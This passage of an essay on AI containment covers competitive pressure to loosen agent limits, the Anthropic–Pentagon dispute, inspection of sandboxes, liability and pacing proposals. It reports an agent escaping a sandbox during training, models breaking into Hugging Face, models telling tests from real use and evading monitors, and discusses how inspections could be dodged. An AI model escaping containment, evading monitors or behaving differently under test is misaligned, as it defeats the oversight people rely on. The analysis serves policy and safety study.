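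A matching clause also has no effect on developers who don't mind if others follow them. Peter Steinberger, for example, had no OpenClaw sales to lose if other companies loosened their agents' limits. In such cases, the clause allows careful companies to loosen their limits without making the careless developer any more careful.

Matching competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, although it doesn't promise to delay its models while it does so. If the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in proves much more effective than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it.

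### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Customers can press a developer to loosen its limits even if no rival has done so. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. Anthropic's terms restricted both uses, and the company refused to remove the restrictions.

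These were limits on use, which differ from a sandbox because they forbid certain purposes regardless of what the system can reach. A sandboxed model could still pick targets from a list of photographs, and an agent with access to a whole military network could still operate under a ban on surveillance. The dispute is relevant to containment because it involved the same commercial problem, in which a supplier wanted to keep a restriction that an important customer wanted removed.

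The department responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label more typically given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government also ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic and told military contractors they couldn't do even unrelated business with it.

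Two courts then reached very different conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to switch from Claude to another supplier.

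On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for it. One judge dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the court accepted the department's central argument that the department need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The argument is serious, because a commander who discovers during a battle that the software won't do something can't stop to negotiate.

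Lin's distinction between changing suppliers and punishing one matters for the theory as well as the law. Suppose a military contract is worth $100 million to a developer, and its business with other agencies and military contractors is worth $1 billion. If the military buys elsewhere, keeping the restriction costs the developer $100 million. If the government also cuts off the developer's other business, the cost rises to $1.1 billion. The government made it more expensive to keep a restriction in this dispute, whereas the SEC took away the advantage of skipping a safety check in stock trading.

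Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck told TechRound's *Experts Comment* that the designation punished the lab with the highest safety score and was "the signal every other lab reads". Another contributor, Stanislav Kazanov, said it showed the market that caution is a commercial liability. Both claims are plausible, but neither commentator names a developer that loosened its limits because of the designation.

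### Replacing a supplier that refuses

A developer's refusal keeps AI out of a weapon only if the customer can't buy a good enough substitute. Suppose five developers could do the job and each is 70% likely to refuse, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is only 17%. The customer needs just one willing supplier, so the restriction again depends on the least careful developer.

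The US military had other suppliers to choose from. TechRound reports, for example, that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, was deployed in national security settings. But switching suppliers doesn't by itself remove the limits. If the new contract contains the same prohibitions in different words, Anthropic loses a customer but the same limits still apply. The contract could instead promise only that the military will obey the law, in which case Anthropic's refusal changes little except which company the military pays.

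Even if another developer is willing to supply a substitute, installing it takes time, and it may be worse at the job. The harshness of the government's response may be only weak evidence that Claude was hard to replace. A customer with an equally good alternative could have left, but the government would have had reason to respond harshly anyway if it wanted to punish Anthropic or warn other suppliers, as Lin's finding of retaliation implies.

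Refusing can still be worthwhile when a substitute exists. It may delay the use, and it forces the customer to look for a supplier that will agree. In this case, it also brought the question into court. These benefits are much smaller than the benefit of preventing the use altogether.

### Why armed forces want faster decisions

A military defender who waits for human approval may lose the chance to act. Suppose a radar detects a missile 40 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre per second. It will arrive in 40 seconds. If the system needs 5 seconds to track it and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, an officer has 20 seconds to decide. A missile twice as fast would arrive in 20 seconds, leaving the officer no time.

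Faster missiles are the strongest argument for moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. An officer who must approve each interception is too slow to stop them, but one who supervises an automatic system can still switch it off if it starts firing at airliners. However, the officer can usually step in only after the first mistake. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people, and warn that greater autonomy would leave people fewer chances to intervene in time.

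A rival's choice has a more direct effect in military competition than in business. A company can keep its own restrictions when a rival sells a faster agent, as long as it accepts lower sales. But when an enemy builds a faster missile, a country's officers have less time to decide, even if the country never changes its own policy.

However, the case for autonomy in missile defence applies to only some military uses. Analysts searching surveillance records usually have hours or days, and so do planners choosing a bridge to bomb next week. Human approval would slow them down but wouldn't make their task impossible. The case therefore doesn't justify removing every limit on weapons, and it has very little bearing on surveillance.

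Armed forces also want autonomy for reasons besides speed, including cost. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, which found that reducing the number of people needed offered the greatest potential for savings. In 2000, Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. An unmanned aircraft can still have a remote pilot who makes every decision, but the armed forces then have a financial reason to automate the pilot's job too.

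The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so it leaves room for a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can intervene.

### When a rival's laxity did not spread

Developers don't always follow the least careful among them. Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents with more limits than OpenClaw had, and most US stock trading went through a risk check even when naked access was at its peak. Two events in the summer of 2026 tested the newer safety frameworks more directly.

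OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, about six months after Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. The pause lasted two weeks and was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model at the critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI had determined that its Astra model might be at that level for cybersecurity.

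OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival without monitoring could therefore do about 20% more of the same work on the same chips. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage, although the break-in had given it strong reasons of its own to be careful. The pause was also limited, since smaller training runs continued and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its finding.

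The other event, also in August, was Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, a hacking model with weak safeguards. The model was close to what OpenAI's clause describes, but OpenAI tightened its own safeguards instead of relaxing them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI also planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first.

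The difference in ability probably explains much of this. Astra was OpenAI's most capable public model, so releasing it without safeguards would have given attackers something that GLM-5.3 didn't, and OpenAI couldn't easily have argued that this added no meaningful risk. A careless developer gives the leaders little excuse to relax their safeguards while it is months behind, but would give them a much better excuse if it caught up. No such case has tested the clause yet, and OpenAI may change the clause before one does, because the company is rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

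Anthropic also behaved more cautiously than its new policy required, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public. This counts against the idea that it dropped its promise to pause because it had a much stronger model to sell. A sceptic might suspect that because Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on the day the policy took effect.

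## How a rule on containment could be checked and enforced

Anthropic's promise to delay in a close race depends on strong evidence that its competitors are careful, and such evidence is hard to get. When the billing engineer restarts Codex with the "yolo" command, the agent can reach everything her account can. The model, the chips it runs on and the electricity they use stay the same, so nobody outside her company could tell until the agent did something they noticed.

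### What an inspector would have to see

To confirm that a developer keeps an agent contained, an inspector needs to see the agent's sandbox and permission-prompt settings, its credentials, and a record of its actions. The record matters because anyone with the right access can change the settings in seconds.

Suppose a developer drops its restrictions on one day in twenty, and an inspector makes four surprise visits a year. The chance that at least one visit falls on an unrestricted day is about 19%. The chance of catching the developer could be even lower, because staff could restore the restrictions while the inspector signs in. A continuous log would work much better, if the developer can't edit it.

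Containment is in one respect easier to test than a model's behaviour, because the result doesn't depend on how the model acts during the test. An inspector can test a network block by trying to send data through it. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well for an inspector may behave differently later.

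Large computing clusters are much easier to monitor than software settings. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that software crosses borders easily and can change instantly, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them.

Chips can also carry security features that help an inspector. Each could hold a secret key for signing messages, which would let a regulator check its location. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed reply within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the computer that contacted it. Other features could restrict which chips connect to each other, or require a new licence after a set amount of computing.

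These features show where the chips are and how much they compute, but not what an agent running on them can reach. Aguirre suggests reporting requirements for models that run at more than 10^18 operations a second, which takes roughly a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight such chips can run many downloadable models, yet its capacity is less than a hundredth of that threshold. Aguirre also describes chips that prove which code and data went into training a model. The same method might one day prove that an agent ran inside approved sandbox software, which would be much closer to what a containment rule needs.

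### Where the model runs

An outsider can check a hosted product, such as Muse or a Dot, by buying a subscription and asking the agent to do something that requires approval. The developer also has logs of the agent's actions on its servers. Coding agents are harder to check because the model may run on the developer's servers while the sandbox is on the customer's computer. The developer could report how many customers use bypass mode, but might not know how many of them put the agent in a container first.

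Customers cannot see the agents a company uses for its own research, so an inspector would have to be inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of them is to embed evaluators with employee-like access. These evaluators could see an agent's permissions change from week to week, which an annual audit would probably miss.

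*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check what a company does with its chips. The company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with which model. It would then publish the share of its computing that goes to each kind of work. In the paper's example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of computing without a slowdown and 20% with one. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

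That would be accurate enough to verify a large slowdown but much less useful for containment, because one unrestricted agent can do serious harm with a tiny fraction of a company's computing. If the 6% refers to all computing, a company with 500,000 chips could hide the work of 30,000 of them. The logs would help more if each entry also recorded the agent's permissions.

Nobody can inspect every computer that runs a downloaded model. Aguirre argues that regulators should assume people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. For open-weight models, a rule therefore has to apply before release, or at the services that agents need in order to act. Applying it before release only delays uncontained use if another developer will publish a similar model a few months later.

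### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. Companies must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. Most of this describes a human "on the loop". For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, the Act generally goes further and requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

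These duties apply to listed uses, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and to AI in certain regulated products. An agent that corrects invoices would not normally be covered. The duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

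California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is more relevant to the leading developers. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

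Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires a sandbox. The Act uses the word for a programme in which regulators supervise companies while they try out new systems. A company could comply with the Act's Article 14 by giving a supervisor a stop button. In California, it could comply by explaining why it thinks its agents don't need a sandbox. If it promises one in its framework, the state can fine it for breaking the promise, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

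The US government has intervened more directly in individual releases. It restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice within about five weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such interventions can determine who gets a model and when, but a customer who has the model can still run it without a sandbox.

### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | How it works | Who must comply | How a defector escapes |
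|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A regulator sets limits, inspects and fines | Developers covered by the law | Loosens settings between inspections, or works abroad |
| Liability | Courts make those responsible pay for harm | Anyone a victim can identify and sue | Has too little money to pay, or hides its part in the harm |
| Gateway controls | Services that agents need refuse or limit risky ones | Cloud hosts, payment firms, websites and software stores | Uses its own hardware, or makes its agent look like a person |
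| Cheap containment | Better software leaves little to gain by dropping limits | Nobody | Doesn't use the software |

A legal duty deters a developer only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what the developer gains by violating it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, dropping restrictions gained a developer $1 million a year. If an inspector has a 19% chance of catching the violation, the fine must exceed about $5.4 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so at the same chance of detection, a single fine would deter only violations that gain the developer less than about $190,000. Bad publicity or several violations at once could increase the penalty.

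### Liability for the most dangerous combination

Aguirre's proposal concentrates liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. They would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved they had been careless. Executives could in some cases face personal or criminal liability, and a judge could order a company to stop a clearly dangerous activity.

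A system that lacks one of the three properties would qualify for a "safe harbour", where the ordinary rules of fault apply. Aguirre's examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a capable, general system that is largely unable to act by itself. This would give developers a financial reason to keep a powerful system contained.

But autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to change, since a user can switch on bypass mode in seconds. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to stop people from easily making a very general and capable system autonomous. A court would have to decide whether a product with a bypass mode still qualifies for the safe harbour. If it does, developers could escape strict liability by shipping agents with safe defaults and leaving customers to change them.

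Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full loss from any of the companies responsible. This would partly solve the problem of the small firm that can't pay. Take the start-up worth $10 million that gains $5 million by accepting a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. If it builds its agent on a large company's model, victims could collect the other $990 million from that company. The large company's expected loss would be almost $20 million, so it would have a strong reason to require a sandbox in the contract and check that the start-up used it. It might also refuse to supply small firms.

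This wouldn't work if the start-up used a free model from a publisher that had little money or was based where the victims couldn't enforce a judgment. Aguirre concedes that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm to the public, and wants regulation to do that instead. But liability rules can be put in place sooner, since legislators can clarify who pays before they agree on detailed technical standards.

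The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends no-fault liability for defective products to software, and member countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but a company whose agent deleted its invoices would have to rely on its contract or other law.

### Controls at gateways

AI agents have no single checkpoint like a stock exchange, but most need help from other businesses to do anything significant. An agent that sells goods needs a way to take payment, and one that runs day and night usually needs a server.

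A cloud host could require customers to run agents in an approved sandbox. A payment firm could issue an agent a card with a $100 limit and ask its owner to approve anything larger. Websites could require agents to identify themselves, and software stores could reject products that turn off approval prompts by default. These controls could apply to agents built on downloaded models as well as hosted ones, and whoever enforces them wouldn't need to know who developed the agent.

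However, an agent that uses its owner's browser and password can look much like the owner. A website that blocks agents that identify themselves but fails to spot disguised ones would encourage developers to disguise their agents. Gateways also have little effect on intrusions, which happen without the website's permission. Stronger security would have helped more against the models that broke into Hugging Face than a rule about customers.

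Gateways also compete with each other. A payment firm that adds a prompt to every purchase may lose business to one that doesn't, and Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions. If gateway controls are voluntary, the competition to drop restrictions could shift from AI developers to the businesses that serve their agents. A law covering every payment firm would avoid this, as Rule 15c3-5 did for brokers. It would also be easier to enforce than a law covering everyone who might run an agent, because governments already license and inspect payment firms.

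### Making containment cheap

Sotala and Yampolskiy recommend easy, inexpensive confinement software, which would reduce what developers gain by dropping restrictions. If better tools cut that gain from $1 million to $100,000 a year, the fine needed to deter this at a 19% chance of detection falls from $5.4 million to $540,000. Careful developers would also lose less business to careless ones, even if nobody pays a fine.

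This is the only one of the four remedies that doesn't require finding whoever is breaking the rule. It can reach small teams and users of open-weight models because they can adopt free software without a regulator knowing they exist. Coding agents provide some evidence that it can work. Sandboxes removed most of their permission prompts, and automated review approved most of the rest, although auto mode still let through about a tenth of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

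Sotala and Yampolskiy add that confinement is much less reliable when developers add it to a finished system than when they design the system for it. Cheap software installed later may therefore give weaker protection than a sandbox built into the product. Such software also does nothing to stop people who free an AI for moral reasons or out of desperation, because they aren't trying to save money. And when an agent needs to act on a live system to be useful, any sandbox that prevents this will make it less useful.

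### Proposals to slow down together

The remedies so far limit what an agent can do. Much of the 2026 debate was instead about limiting how capable AI becomes, which would also limit the damage an unrestricted agent could do.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the company blog SmarterX. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and SmarterX later counted over 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate pause. They appealed to government because no single lab could risk slowing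 down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers would not go below an agreed value until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

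On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't give a value for this threshold, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

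OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious developers will fall behind less cautious ones. According to Constantin, the company stopped work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a sandbox during training, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI does, however, benefit from presenting the pause as a sacrifice.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three problems with using this measure as a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards.

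A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on perplexity, the pretraining measure, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes a similar problem with limits on computing power, because some training methods produce more capable models than others with the same amount of it.

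Kaplan's second problem is that a developer could make its score look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly but could still do almost any job. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, but think other pacing proposals are better.

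The third problem is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research. Skill at evading monitors matters most for containment, because a person "on the loop" can't stop an action that monitoring misses.

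None of these proposals requires a sandbox. They are easier to enforce than a sandboxing rule because training a frontier model takes a large cluster, which an inspector can find, whereas removing a sandbox takes one command. However, they do not address models that already exist.

Aguirre would limit computing directly, with caps of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations a second for running a model. These caps are easier to verify than perplexity, but they weaken as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, a developer could match today's 10^27-operation model with about 6 × 10^25 operations in three years, and the cap would have to fall by the same factor to remain as strict.

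### Objections to enforcement

**Rules may move the work abroad.** Sotala and Yampolskiy cite James Hughes's argument that outlawing a technology only sends it to other countries, and warn that one uncooperative nation might cause a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that developers can usually evade a local ban by moving.

If California regulated sales as well as development, a company that moved its engineers overseas would still have to contain the agents it sells to Californians. This would protect the company's customers, but an agent running abroad could still attack other people's servers in California. Aguirre proposes controlling the chips, with the United States and China each deciding not to build superintelligence and then verifying the other's compliance. This is more practical than searching for software because few companies manufacture the chips. But it would do little about a six-month-old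 open-weight model running on a single server, so countries would still need good defences against such models.

**The burden may fall mostly on careful firms.** Careful developers will pay for audits and keep honest logs, while careless ones may falsify their records or never register. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that rules may fail if developers privately regard them as a nuisance and follow only the letter of them. Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on small firms. A $500,000 audit would take 5% of a firm's revenue if it earns $10 million, but only 0.001% if it earns $50 billion.

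California avoids this by exempting smaller companies from its main duties, but that leaves start-ups with little to lose free to take risks. It might be better to make audits cheaper for products that use standard sandbox software, since the auditor would have less to examine. Abiri also replies that good rules can help companies, citing an American pilot programme in which 67% of participants said a risk-management framework had streamlined their work. Companies that join a pilot probably favour rules more than most, so this is weak evidence about reluctant firms. A more convincing reply is that careful firms already lose customers to careless rivals, and enforcement would reduce those losses, but only if it caught the careless firms.

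**Rules may block useful agents.** If the law required a person to approve every action, the billing agent would have to wait all night for permission to run a harmless test. People would also lose agents that have to act quickly, such as one that shuts down a server under attack.

Regulators can reduce this loss by basing the rule on what an action could damage. An agent could edit a copy of the billing code freely, but it would have to pass an automated check before connecting to a new server and get a person's approval before issuing a refund above a set amount. Aguirre adds that people can get most of the benefits of AI from controllable tools, and that good regulation changes the direction of innovation rather than the amount. He admits that some medical advances would take longer without more powerful systems, and calls this "a real cost".
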